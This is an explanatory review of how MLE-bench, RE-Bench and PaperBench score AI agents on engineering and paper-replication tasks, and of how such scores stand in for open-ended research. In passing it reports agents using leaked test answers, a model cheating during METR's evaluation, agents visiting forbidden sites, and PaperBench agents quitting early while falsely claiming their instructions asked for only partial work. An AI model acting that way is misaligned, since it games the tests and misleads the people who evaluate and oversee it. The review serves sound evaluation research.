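# Paper replication and machine-learning engineering tasks as stand-ins for open-ended research

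## What scored research tasks are and what they stand in for

Paper replication and machine-learning engineering tasks test AI systems on research-like work. In an engineering task, the system might train a model to predict taxi fares. In a replication task, it rebuilds a published paper's experiments from the text alone. The work takes hours or days, and a program or marking scheme scores the result. AI companies and outside evaluators use these scores to judge how close AI systems are to doing AI research themselves.

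That judgment matters because many forecasts of very fast AI progress assume that AI will take over AI research. AI already does some of this work. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour, whereas before June the AI total had been below the human one. These figures count running time, and a system can run all day without producing anything useful. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people at the company still set the priorities and assess the results. The questions are therefore how much of research these systems can do and whether anyone can reliably check their work.

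### One run, from data to score

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turns 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, into tests for AI. One concerns taxi fares in New York City. The original training data holds about 55 million trips, and *MLE-bench* sets aside 9,914 of them as a new test set, with the fares hidden.

The AI system starts with a machine with one graphics processor, a folder of data, a description of the competition and a page of instructions. It has 24 hours to produce a single file with a predicted fare for every test trip. It must train a model to make the predictions rather than fill them in by hand, and it may not look up other people's solutions. A tool checks that the file has the right format but gives no information about the score. When time is up, grading code compares the predictions with the hidden fares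 and ranks the result against those of the people who entered the original competition. A result that would have earned at least a bronze medal counts as a success.

A language model only produces text, so to do any of this it needs a *scaffold*, a program that prompts it, runs the commands it writes, feeds back the output and decides when to stop. The model and scaffold together make up the *agent*. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition. Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o in three scaffolds. It won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, which was built for Kaggle competitions, but in only 4.4% and 0.8% with two general-purpose scaffolds. Part of the gap is probably because the agent often quit early in the general-purpose scaffolds, sometimes within minutes, despite instructions to use the whole day, while AIDE kept prompting for improvements. A benchmark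 score therefore applies to a particular combination of model and scaffold, and a low score may reflect a poor scaffold as much as a weak model.

The *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt, including failed commands and abandoned drafts. It contains a lot that the score leaves out. For example, two attempts can earn the same medal even if one was careful and the other was lucky. By reading trajectories, Chan and colleagues found that agents ended their own runs by overloading the machine's memory or disk, and that they rarely considered how long their code would take.

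The agent works in a *graded environment*, which consists of the task, its data, tools and time limit, and a fixed procedure for scoring the result. Lupidi and colleagues define each of their 20 tasks by a problem, a dataset and a metric. In one, the agent must predict how closely two sentences are related, using a standard collection of sentence pairs called SICK. The metric is the correlation between the predicted and true ratings, and the score to beat is the best published result, 0.854. The problem, dataset, metric and target score are all set before the agent starts.

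### Why research is hard to score

Researchers seldom get their work as a scored task. Chan and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing their own benchmark, that real AI research often lacks even a clear problem statement, and that researchers have to work out the right dataset and metric. In *open-ended research*, the question, the method or the standard of success is not fixed in advance. Such work draws on *research judgment*, the ability to choose good questions and experiments and to tell when a result is good enough. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent cannot make these decisions by optimizing a metric. No metric shows which hypotheses are worth testing or when a failing approach is beyond saving.

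Peer review, in which experts read and judge the work, is the obvious alternative, but its results are noisy. In 2014 and again in 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees. According to Kirgis and colleagues' summary, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try. Machine-written papers are also quick to produce, so a developer can submit dozens and announce only the one that was accepted. An acceptance is then weak evidence that the system reliably does good research.

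More careful marking is possible, but it takes more expert time. Kirgis and colleagues ran what they call a shadow evaluation, in which they gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' own authors to review the results. These reviewers knew the questions as well as anyone, but each review took days, so the study covers only two papers. Two cases can expose a failure, but they are too few to show whether this month's model is slightly better than last month's, which a company deciding on safeguards would want to know.

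Engineering and replication tasks both avoid the problem by starting from a target that already exists. In a Kaggle competition, the organizers have already picked the question, cleaned the data and chosen the metric, and past entrants' scores are available for comparison. In a replication, the published paper provides the question, the method and the results that a faithful rebuild should show.

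*Replication* here means rebuilding a paper's experiments from the text, with new code. *Reproduction* is the easier job of re-running existing code to obtain the reported results. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests replication and forbids agents to consult the original authors' code. Agents submit a whole codebase, which no simple program can grade, so *PaperBench* uses a *rubric*, a weighted tree of requirements written with the help of one of the original paper's authors.

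The way these tasks are chosen makes the scores fairer, but it also removes most of the occasions on which a researcher has to decide what the problem is. Chan and colleagues began with 5,673 finished competitions, cut the list to 586 by dropping the less carefully vetted ones, and kept 75 after a manual screening. Each competition they kept had to have a description without major ambiguities and a metric that the benchmark's own code could compute. Starace and colleagues excluded purely theoretical papers, papers that needed new data from human participants, and papers too vague to replicate from the text. Where the remaining papers left gaps, the original authors supplied written clarifications.

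### Three benchmarks

Three collections of such tasks come up repeatedly in the debate. MLE-bench (October 2024) compares agents with the human leaderboards of 75 Kaggle competitions. RE-Bench (November 2024), from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, gives agents and human experts the same seven research-engineering problems under time limits. PaperBench (April 2025) has agents replicate 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning and grades the replications against 8,316 requirements.

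The benchmarks' makers disagree about how close each one comes to research. Chan and colleagues describe some MLE-bench tasks as open research problems. Starace and colleagues, several of whom also worked on MLE-bench, call many Kaggle competitions dated and relatively simple, and they consider the RE-Bench problems more self-contained than a replication. Lupidi and colleagues, who compare benchmarks by the stages of scientific work they cover, say that MLE-bench and RE-Bench test hypothesis generation and that PaperBench does not, since the paper supplies the hypotheses. That seems right, but a hypothesis in a Kaggle competition is a guess about what will improve a given score, which is much narrower than a guess about what is true or worth knowing.

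### Measuring agents and testing overseers

People use scored tasks for two purposes, which place different demands on the tasks. The more familiar one is to measure whether agents can do research.

The MLE-bench and PaperBench papers both offer their benchmarks as measures for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A safety framework is a company's published plan for what it will do as its models become more dangerous. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, for example, defines capability levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes countermeasures, and one set of levels concerns machine-learning research and development. Such a framework needs a way to tell when a model is approaching a level, and a benchmark is a natural candidate.

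OpenAI has used both of its benchmarks this way. In December 2025, it released GPT-5.2-Codex with a system card, or safety document, whose section on AI self-improvement lists results on 30 MLE-bench competitions and ten PaperBench papers. By the September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had moved to a set of five evaluations that did not include paper replication. It kept a revised MLE-bench of 72 problems, having replaced tasks that had reached *saturation*, meaning that scores were too high to separate strong systems.

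Scores on the original version had climbed quickly. In October 2024, the best agent on the leaderboard in the code repository for OpenAI's *MLE-bench* won medals in 17% of attempts. By February 2026, the top entry won medals in 78%, but its makers acknowledged that their agent used test answers that had leaked into the task files. The best entry without such an acknowledgment reached 61%.

Benchmark scores can carry weight in judgments about a model's capabilities even when the evaluators distrust their own measurement. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, measured by the time the task would take a person. METR excluded the attempts in which the model had cheated and arrived at a best estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. It did not consider this a robust measurement, so it relied on other benchmark scores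 that OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend, to conclude that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and development.

The other purpose of scored tasks is to test an *overseer* in alignment experiments. The overseer is the person or model that must decide whether an agent's work is sound. Suppose a company wants to know whether its reviewers can tell good AI-written research from bad. It needs research whose quality it already knows, which scored tasks provide and open-ended research does not. The experimenter can hide the score, show the overseer the work, and compare the overseer's verdict with the correct one, called the *ground truth*.

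Starace and colleagues ran a small experiment along these lines, mainly to check whether they could trust their own marking. Human experts marked attempts at replicating five papers, requirement by requirement. *LLM judges*, language models that mark work in place of a human expert, then graded the same attempts. On a scale where 1 means full agreement with the human marks, the judge they adopted scored 0.83, and random guessing scored 0.49. The experts' marks served as the ground truth, so the experiment could not have detected a mistake that the experts made too. OpenAI's evaluations of GPT-6 Astra include a different example, a set of six auditing tasks. The model has to rediscover misbehaviour or faulty training environments that OpenAI had already found in its real research experiments, without a hint about what to look for.

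A task used to measure agents has to require the abilities that research requires, while a task used to test overseers has to produce work that goes wrong in the ways research does and is about as hard to check. A defect that ruins a task for one purpose may leave it usable for the other. In one MLE-bench competition, about requests for free pizza, a field in the data reveals the outcome, so a perfect score is trivial to get and isn't evidence of engineering skill. A submission that uses this field could still be a fair test of whether an overseer notices where the predictions came from, as long as the experimenter knows about the leak and doesn't treat the score as ground truth.

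Both purposes depend on what is lost when scored work stands in for open-ended research. The shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues give a first indication. Their agents completed all of the engineering without human help, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. This evidence is weak, because there were only two papers and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, but it is the pattern to expect if scored tasks capture the engineering in research and miss much of the judgment. In that case, a company that relied on the scores would conclude too early that its models can do research, and an overseer who had proved reliable on replications might still approve a well-executed answer to the wrong question.

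## Scoring engineering work by a measured result: MLE-bench and RE-Bench

MLE-bench and RE-Bench score an agent on what it produces, such as a file of predictions or a faster program. Nobody has to read the code or judge the reasoning, so grading is quick and doesn't vary between graders. But someone has to decide beforehand what counts as a better result and how good a result must be. MLE-bench bases its standard on the results of past Kaggle entrants, and RE-Bench on those of experts who did the same tasks as the agents.

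### How a competition becomes a test

Chan and colleagues manually screened 586 Kaggle competitions and kept 75, each checked by at least two machine-learning engineers from leading AI companies. Each competition had to have a clear description and a computable metric, and winning a medal had to take skills relevant to modern machine learning. The training and test data also had to come from the same distribution, meaning that the examples an agent learns from resemble those it is tested on.

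The 75 competitions cover 15 types of problem. In one, entrants predict how mRNA vaccine molecules degrade, and in another they look for ink in scans of ancient scrolls. The engineers sorted the competitions by how long an experienced engineer would need to reach a sensible solution, not counting the time spent training models. They rated 22 as low complexity (under two hours), 38 as medium (two to ten hours) and 15 as high (more than ten hours).

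Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a competition ends. In those cases, Chan and colleagues built a new test set from the public training data, usually by setting aside a tenth of it. Some competitions needed a different split. In the H&M competition, entrants predict what the clothing retailer's customers will buy, so the new test set is the last seven days of recorded purchases. A competition about kidney images had only eight training images, and Chan and colleagues used three of them as the test set.

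MLE-bench compares an agent's score on the new test set with human scores on the old one, so the two sets need to be about equally hard. Chan and colleagues checked this by grading each competition's example submission on both sets and confirming that the scores were similar. This check doesn't catch every problem. For example, their list of known faults in the code repository includes a speech-recognition competition whose rebuilt test set shares speakers with the training data, which probably makes it easier than the original. They have put off such repairs until a second version of the benchmark because changes now would invalidate the scores already on the leaderboard.

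### Medals as the standard of success

Kaggle can keep two leaderboards for a competition, a public one that entrants see as they work and a private one. Chan and colleagues rank agents against the private one, because they found that some entries had been tuned too closely to the public one. The place needed for a medal depends on how many teams took part:

| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
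|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus one for every 500 extra teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus one for every 500 extra teams |

MLE-bench applies Kaggle's medal rules, even to competitions that awarded no medals at the time. The rules are meant to make a medal stand for a similar achievement in any competition, so the cutoffs depend on the number of teams. The lowest place that earns a bronze medal is 32nd in a field of 80 teams and 200th in a field of 2,000.

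A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the entries' scores are. The repository's list of faults includes three competitions whose top and median scores barely differ. In these, a tiny improvement can lift a middling entry to a medal, and that medal counts as much as any other towards the headline figure, the percentage of attempts that win any medal. Chan and colleagues also report the raw scores, but these are hard to combine because competitions use different measures, such as the percentage of images labelled correctly or an error in dollars.

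The comparison with people is only rough, because each side has advantages. Human entrants often had weeks or months, and many could submit up to five times a day and see their scores on the public leaderboard. An agent has a single day and can check only the format of its file, so it has to hold back some of its training data to test its predictions. But it can use methods that didn't exist when the older competitions ran. A medal therefore shows that a result would have ranked well at the time, not that the agent would beat the same people today. A perfect score would still be remarkable, since only nine people have ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions.

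### The 2024 results

The best agent in October 2024 was OpenAI's o1-preview in the AIDE scaffold, which won medals in 16.9% of attempts. GPT-4o came second in the same scaffold with 8.7%, followed by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 7.6% and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with 3.0%.

Many of the failures were basic. o1-preview submitted a file in 98% of its attempts but a valid one in only 83%. GPT-4o submitted a valid file in 55% of its attempts. The agents could have caught these errors with the format checker, which their instructions encouraged them to use, but they didn't always use it.

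More than half of o1-preview's medals were gold. It won gold in 9.4% of attempts, or about seven of the 75 competitions, and silver or bronze in another 7.5%. Seven golds is more than the five Kaggle requires for its Grandmaster title, but Chan and colleagues note that some of the competitions never gave medals, that the datasets and grading differ slightly from the originals, and that the agents had newer technology than many of the people they were ranked against.

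Because agents vary a lot from run to run, Chan and colleagues also asked how often an agent would win if it had several tries. They ran o1-preview 16 times on each competition and used a measure called *pass@k*. Suppose an agent makes n attempts at a competition and c of them win a medal. Pass@k is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, include at least one winner:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

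Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and the fraction is the chance that every attempt drawn is a failure. If four of 16 runs succeed, 66 of the 120 possible pairs of runs contain two failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 66/120, or 0.45, while pass@1 is 0.25. The benchmark's figure is the average pass@k over all 75 competitions.

With eight attempts, o1-preview's score rose from 16.9% to 34.1%. GPT-4o needed six attempts to reach 17.0%, about what o1-preview achieved with one.

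With eight attempts instead of one, the share of competitions in which o1-preview won a medal roughly doubled, from 16.9% to 34.1%. If it had had the same 16.9% chance in every competition, eight independent attempts would have raised that share to about 77%. The smaller increase means that the agent kept winning in the same minority of competitions and rarely or never won in most of the others. Its low score was therefore mainly due to competitions that were too hard for it, and much less to bad luck.

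Pass@k can also overstate how well an agent would do if it could submit only one of its k attempts, because it counts a competition as won if any of them would have earned a medal. In MLE-bench the agent never sees its score, so it may not know which attempt to submit. The figure for eight attempts is therefore an upper limit on what it could achieve by making eight and submitting the one it judges best.

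Giving GPT-4o more time helped only a little. When Chan and colleagues raised the limit from 24 hours per competition to 100, its score rose from 8.7% to 11.8%. They graded its best attempt so far every hour and found that many of the medals came within the first couple of hours. The number of medals sometimes fell because AIDE had replaced a winning solution with a worse one that it mistakenly rated higher.

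Changing the number of graphics processors made no clear difference to GPT-4o's score. It scored 9.1% with none and 10.2% with two, both within the noise of the standard result. In the logs Chan and colleagues read from the two-processor runs, the agent never tried to use the second processor.

### Two tests for contamination

All of these competitions are public, and so are many of the winning solutions. A model may have been trained on them, which would raise its score without making it better at new problems. This is called *contamination*. In early experiments, GPT-4's base model (the version trained only to predict text) could reproduce several rows of the dataset from Kaggle's well-known Titanic competition after seeing the first few.

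Chan and colleagues tested GPT-4o for contamination in two ways. The first relied on a language model's tendency to assign higher probabilities to text it has seen in training. For each competition, they took the main page and the five most popular discussion posts, which typically come from winners explaining their approach. They then measured the average probability that GPT-4o's base model gave to each successive token, a word or piece of a word. If the agent's results had depended on memory of these pages, it should have done better in competitions whose pages received higher probabilities, but they found no such correlation.

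For the second test, the researchers rewrote all 75 competition descriptions to remove each competition's name, any mention of Kaggle and other details that weren't strictly needed. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of attempts with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5% with the originals.

Both results count against the idea that GPT-4o was simply reciting old solutions. The second test could have missed a small effect, since each figure is uncertain by around one percentage point. It also changed only the descriptions, so a model might still have recognized a competition from its data files. Chan and colleagues accept that subtler contamination is possible and do not claim that their results will hold for future models. These limits matter more now than in 2024, because the highest-scoring agents run on newer models, which had more chance to train on material about the competitions and MLE-bench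 itself.

### Scores since 2024

Chan and colleagues maintain a leaderboard that breaks down the rise in scores by the competitions' complexity. The table gives the percentage of attempts that won a medal and leaves out agents whose makers acknowledged using leaked answers.

| Agent | Model | Date | Low | Medium | High | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | October 2024 | 36 | 8 | 12 | 17 |
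| AIRA-dojo | o3 | May 2025 | 55 | 22 | 22 | 32 |
| Famou-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | October 2025 | 62 | 37 | 33 | 44 |
| Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | December 2025 | 76 | 58 | 40 | 60 |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | February 2026 | 80 | 58 | 42 | 61 |

Better models explain only part of this. The two versions of Famou-Agent list the same underlying model, yet the second, less than three months later, scored 16 points higher. That gain must have come mostly from the scaffold.

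Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe the earlier version in *The FM Agent*. Several agents first write a varied pool of solutions. The system divides these into groups, called islands, and the model alters and combines the solutions on each island. An evaluator scores the results, the better ones guide the next round, and the islands occasionally exchange solutions. The system can run thousands of these processes at once.

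This kind of search depends on scoring each candidate quickly. Li and colleagues aim it at industrial problems where solutions are fairly easy to evaluate but good ones are very hard to find. A Kaggle competition fits that description well because an agent can hold back some of the training data and use it to score as many candidates as time allows.

Extra time also seems to help agents more than it used to. PiEvolve, an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro, won medals in 52% of attempts with 12 hours and 61% with 24. GPT-4o had gained only three percentage points from a fourfold increase in time. But agents still do much worse on the competitions that the engineers rated most complex. The best entry without acknowledged leaks wins medals in 80% of attempts on low-complexity competitions and 42% on high-complexity ones.

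Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, gives a slightly higher figure of 64.4% for February 2026, achieved by Gemini 3 in a scaffold with search. He cites it among the evidence for a forecast that AI will probably be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. No entry on the benchmark's leaderboard matches this figure. The closest are 62.7%, from an agent that used leaked answers, and 61.3%. The gap is too small to affect any conclusion about the trend. OpenAI's results on its revised version of the benchmark are not directly comparable with any of these.

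High medal rates on MLE-bench may not carry over even to other competitions. Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar (2026), in *ReX-MLE*, tested three agents from the MLE-bench leaderboard (AIDE, ML-Master and R&D-Agent) on medical-imaging challenges, using models including GPT-5. Most submissions ranked in the 0th percentile against human experts. Kenia and colleagues attribute the failures to gaps in both medical knowledge and engineering. None of the three scaffolds tops the MLE-bench leaderboard, and newer ones might do better. But medical-imaging challenges are still machine-learning tasks with a fixed metric, so moving to them from MLE-bench is a much smaller step than moving to open-ended research.

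### RE-Bench and its human experts

The comparison with people is the least rigorous part of MLE-bench, and RE-Bench addresses it. According to AI CERTs, a certification company, METR gave agents and human experts the same number of GPU hours and the same scoring functions. Each of the seven tasks takes a person several hours. In one, Optimize LLM Foundry, the agent gets a script that fine-tunes a language model and has to make it run faster. In another, the agent builds a scaffold for solving programming-contest problems in Rust.

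RE-Bench scores are continuous. CodeSOTA's *RE-Bench*, a page on a site that tracks AI benchmarks, contrasts this with coding tests that an agent either passes or fails. An agent that cuts a minute from the running time scores better than one that cuts ten seconds. MLE-bench's headline figure, however, gives no credit for a near miss.

In most of the tasks, agents can also check their score as they work and use it to decide whether to keep a change. In the Scaling Law Experiment, however, the score stays hidden, so the agent has to decide for itself when its evidence is good enough. (A scaling law is a rule that predicts how a model's performance will change as its size or training grows.)

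Short time limits favoured the agents and long ones favoured the experts. CodeSOTA reports that the best agents of late 2024 stopped improving after about two hours, while the experts kept making progress over tasks that lasted up to eight. Similarly, GPT-4o won many of its MLE-bench medals early in a 100-hour run.

An evaluator can get around this by restarting the agent. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) splits a 32-hour budget into 16 two-hour attempts. The evaluators ran each task 24 times, repeatedly drew samples of 16 runs, and took the highest score in each sample. They used the spread of these highest scores to estimate the uncertainty of the result. This is pass@k adapted to a continuous score. It suits agents that make quick early progress and then get stuck, because each restart gives them another chance and only the best attempt counts.

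Google DeepMind makes an exception for the Scaling Law Experiment, where it uses the average, because the agent can't see its scores in that task and so can't know which of its 16 attempts to submit. Agents don't see their scores in MLE-bench either, so its figure for eight attempts is generous.

To make the tasks comparable, Google DeepMind scales the scores so that a human-written solution counts as 1. It leaves out two of the seven tasks because they need internet access. Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as the earlier Gemini 2.5 models on three of the remaining five and roughly doubled their scores on the other two, Optimize LLM Foundry and the Scaling Law Experiment. With only five tasks, progress on one or two can change the average a lot.

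That average was 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (February 2026). On Optimize LLM Foundry, the newer model cut the script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution.

Both averages are above the human reference, but Google DeepMind concluded that both models were below the alert threshold for its capability levels in AI research. Those levels require much more than beating a particular solution to a task of several hours, especially when the agent gets 16 tries and keeps the best. To reach the automation level, a model would have to be able to do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

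Google DeepMind's reason for using RE-Bench is that it covers only a narrow part of what AI researchers do, so a model that does badly on it is unlikely to speed up AI progress by much. This argument applies only to low scores, and an average of 1.27 is hard to call low. A high score doesn't show that a model would greatly speed up progress, because the tasks leave out so much of the job. Contamination is also a risk because METR has published the tasks and full transcripts of the attempts, as AI CERTs notes, and later models may have trained on them.

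Google DeepMind's later assessments rely on broader descriptions of what its models can do. The August model card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), gives no RE-Bench score. It states that the model can complete individual coding tasks but can't link them into a whole research project without human help. In October, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) presented a "holistic assessment" of the risks from automated AI research. It found no significant acceleration of the research process as a whole, although AI was taking over some parts of it with people still involved.

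### What a metric settles in advance

In the H&M competition, an agent succeeds by predicting next week's purchases. A researcher at the company might first ask whether that is the right thing to predict, since some customers would have bought the same clothes without any recommendation. An agent has no reason to ask this, because the answer can't change its score. In Optimize LLM Foundry, an agent doesn't have to ask whether the script is worth speeding up or whether the researchers should train a different model. Nor does it have to decide when a result is good enough, because the benchmark provides a medal threshold or a reference solution.

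Chan and colleagues concede that real AI research is less clearly specified than their tasks, but argue that the benchmark tests skills at the core of such research, including preparing large datasets, managing long training runs and finding out why a model performs badly. This is a fair defence, because someone without these skills would struggle to test most ideas in machine learning.

An agent still needs some judgment when the metric is fixed. It has to choose an approach, divide its time and decide how far to trust its own measurements. That last decision takes more judgment in MLE-bench than in most of RE-Bench, because the score stays hidden until the end. When AIDE dropped a medal-winning solution for a worse one, it misjudged its own evidence, as researchers sometimes do. An agent that can check its work with the scoring function is largely protected from that mistake.

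The metric also exposes many mistakes that might otherwise go unnoticed. For example, if an agent accidentally trains on its validation data, its model will look better than it is. In a Kaggle competition, a lower score on the hidden test set will usually reveal the error. In open-ended research, the inflated result could become the paper's main finding, and a reviewer would have to read the code to find the mistake.

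## Scoring a replication against a rubric: PaperBench

A machine-learning paper may report dozens of experiments, and no single measurement shows how much of it an agent has replicated. An agent may build the right model but train it on the wrong data, or write good code and never run it. PaperBench breaks each paper into many small requirements, grades each as met or unmet, and combines the grades into a percentage. Unlike MLE-bench's medal count, this score gives credit for partial work, but it is harder to interpret. An agent that scores 30% could have finished about a third of the experiments, or it could have written code for most of them and run hardly any.

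### From the paper to a second machine

One of the 20 papers, *What Will My Model Forget?*, is about predicting which examples a language model will start to get wrong after an update. The agent receives the paper, some clarifications from its authors and a page of instructions. It works on a machine with one graphics processor, can browse the web, and has $1,000 of credit for OpenAI's models in case an experiment needs them. Starace and colleagues limited each attempt to 12 hours in their main experiment, though the benchmark sets no limit.

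The agent must write a folder of code that includes a script to run all the experiments. It never sees the rubric, so it has to work out from the paper which results matter most and how to divide its time among them. This takes some research judgment, even though the paper already supplies the question and the method.

The authors' code is online for almost all of the papers, so each task has a list of websites that the agent may not use, including the authors' repository and any other replications. After a run, a program searches the agent's logs for these addresses, and a person reviews the matches. Starace and colleagues disqualified 10 of their 646 runs this way and scored them zero. Gemini 2.0 Flash accounted for six of the ten, DeepSeek-R1 for three and GPT-4o for one. Searching the logs can't reveal whether a model memorized the code during training. Models from early 2025 were unlikely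 to have done so because the papers were so recent, but the papers are now more than two years old.

When the agent stops, the evaluators copy its folder to a fresh machine and run the script there. Only results from this second run count, so result files left over from the agent's own session don't. The script will fail if it depends on something the agent installed by hand. It may run for up to 12 hours, but the agents' scripts took an average of 5.5 minutes. That is very short for work that involves training models, which suggests that the agents attempted only a small part of the experiments.

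### From pass marks to a percentage

An LLM judge then marks the submission against the paper's rubric. Two engineers draft each rubric and revise it with one of the paper's authors, which takes several weeks. The rubric is a tree, and its top item requires the submission to replicate the paper's main contributions. The engineers divide this item into the separate contributions, then keep dividing those until an expert who knows the paper could check each item in less than 15 minutes. The judge passes or fails each of these final items, which are called leaves. In the rubric for a reinforcement-learning paper, for example, one leaf requires the code to sort rewards into 32 bins in a particular way.

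There are three types of leaf, and the judge sees different files for each. The counts are totals for all 20 papers.

| Type | What the judge decides | What the judge sees, besides the documentation and the script | Leaves | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | Whether the code appears to implement something correctly | Source code | 3,674 | 44% |
| Execution | Whether the second run carried out a particular step | Source code and the log of the run | 4,076 | 49% |
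| Result match | Whether the outcome agrees with the paper | The log and the output files | 566 | 7% |

The rubric for *What Will My Model Forget?* has all three kinds of leaf. One code leaf requires a program that collects a certain language model's answers to a set of test questions and grades them. An execution leaf requires the script to have run one of the paper's forecasting methods, with a component removed, on every model and dataset and to have recorded the scores. The matching result leaf requires those scores to show that the forecasts got worse without the component, but they don't have to equal the paper's numbers.

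Replication means matching a paper's results, so in principle the result leaves would be enough. Starace and colleagues added the other two types because matching results is so hard that most agents would score close to zero on those leaves alone, and the benchmark couldn't measure gradual improvement.

The judge's verdicts combine from the bottom of the tree upwards. Each parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores:

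parent's score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here s is a child's score and w is its weight, which reflects the item's importance relative to its siblings, not its difficulty. Suppose a small rubric has two branches, methods with weight 2 and results with weight 1. The methods branch has two equally weighted leaves and the agent passes one, so the branch scores 1/2. The results branch has three equally weighted leaves and the agent passes two, so it scores 2/3. The total is (2 × 1/2 + 1 × 2/3) / 3, or 0.56.

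The agent in this example passed three of five leaves, or 60%, but scored 56% because each methods leaf is worth a third of the total and each results leaf only a ninth. A leaf's value depends on the weights above it and on how many siblings share them, so the 7% in the table is not the share of the marks that depends on results. A single results leaf near the top of a tree can be worth more than a hundred code leaves near the bottom.

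Each paper also counts for 5% of the final score, however long its rubric is. The rubric for a paper on using neural networks to solve physics equations has 1,963 leaves, almost a quarter of the benchmark's total, while another paper's rubric has 69.

The judge doesn't see the source code when it marks a result leaf, so a program that wrote out numbers copied from the paper might pass that leaf, though it would probably fail the code and execution leaves for the same experiment. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out loopholes in rubrics of this size.

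### What the choice of papers leaves out

PaperBench draws its 20 papers from those selected for talks or special mention at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. GPT-4o did the first round of filtering, and the researchers then read a random selection of the remaining papers. They excluded papers that were theoretical or vague, needed several machines for training, depended on closed models such as GPT-4, or mainly introduced a piece of software. They also excluded papers if most of the authors worked for companies or in countries that would make collaboration difficult. They contacted the teams behind 42 papers and stopped when 20 had agreed to help.

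Most of these filters were necessary to make the benchmark practical, but they excluded a lot of the research that matters most to forecasts of AI progress. Work at the leading AI companies often involves training on many machines and using models that outsiders can't access. A high score on PaperBench would be weak evidence that an agent could replicate that work.

The authors' clarifications also make the task easier by filling gaps in the paper and identifying parts the agent can ignore. Without this help, someone replicating a paper may have to guess a missing setting, try several values, or write to the authors and wait for an answer. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) describes a related difficulty. When a result fails to match, the cause could be a misreading of the paper or a problem with the data, training settings or machine, and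 the evidence may appear only after hours of computation. Agents in PaperBench still face this difficulty, but the clarifications leave fewer possible causes.

An agent may fail to reproduce a result because the paper is wrong. PaperBench has no good way to reward an agent for discovering this, because the rubric treats the published result as correct. An agent that ran a flawless experiment and found no effect would normally lose the marks for that result. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) is closer to what social scientists mean by replication. Its 39 tasks concern claims from the social and behavioural sciences, and the agent has to find new data to test them.

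### The 2025 results

Starace and colleagues ran six models in a simple scaffold called BasicAgent, giving each model three attempts at each paper. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 21.0%. They then tried three of the models in a second scaffold, IterativeAgent.

| Model | BasicAgent (%) | IterativeAgent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0 | 16.1 |
| o1 | 13.2 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0 | – |
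| GPT-4o | 4.1 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.2 | – |
| o3-mini | 2.6 | 8.5 |

BasicAgent lets the model stop at any time. All the models except Claude often stopped early, saying they had finished or had run into a problem they couldn't solve. Many justified this by falsely claiming that their instructions asked for only a partial replication. IterativeAgent removes the option to stop and repeatedly tells the model to take just the next step. With this change, o1's score nearly doubled and Claude's fell, which reversed their ranking. The researchers suspect their new prompts happened to suit OpenAI's models. Either way, the 2025 scores are poor evidence about which of the two was better at replication.

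Scores also varied a lot between attempts. In IterativeAgent, o3-mini made three attempts at the same paper and scored 68%, 54% and 14%.

The breakdown by type of leaf is more informative than the totals:

| | Code (%) | Execution (%) | Results (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| o1, IterativeAgent | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| o1, IterativeAgent, 36 hours | 42.4 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
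| Best human attempts, three papers | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 |

The execution and result leaves could have added only about 2.5 points to Claude's 21.0, even if they had carried all the weight on every paper, so the rest must have come from code that looked correct to the judge. o1 earned its 24.4% without matching a single result. These agents could write much of the code a replication needs, but they almost never got it to produce the paper's findings.

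The human scores come from eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were working towards one. Three people attempted each of four papers, and participants worked on the papers they felt most confident about. After a week, only the person with the best attempt at each paper continued. On the three papers where the best attempt lasted 48 hours, those attempts averaged 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for o1.

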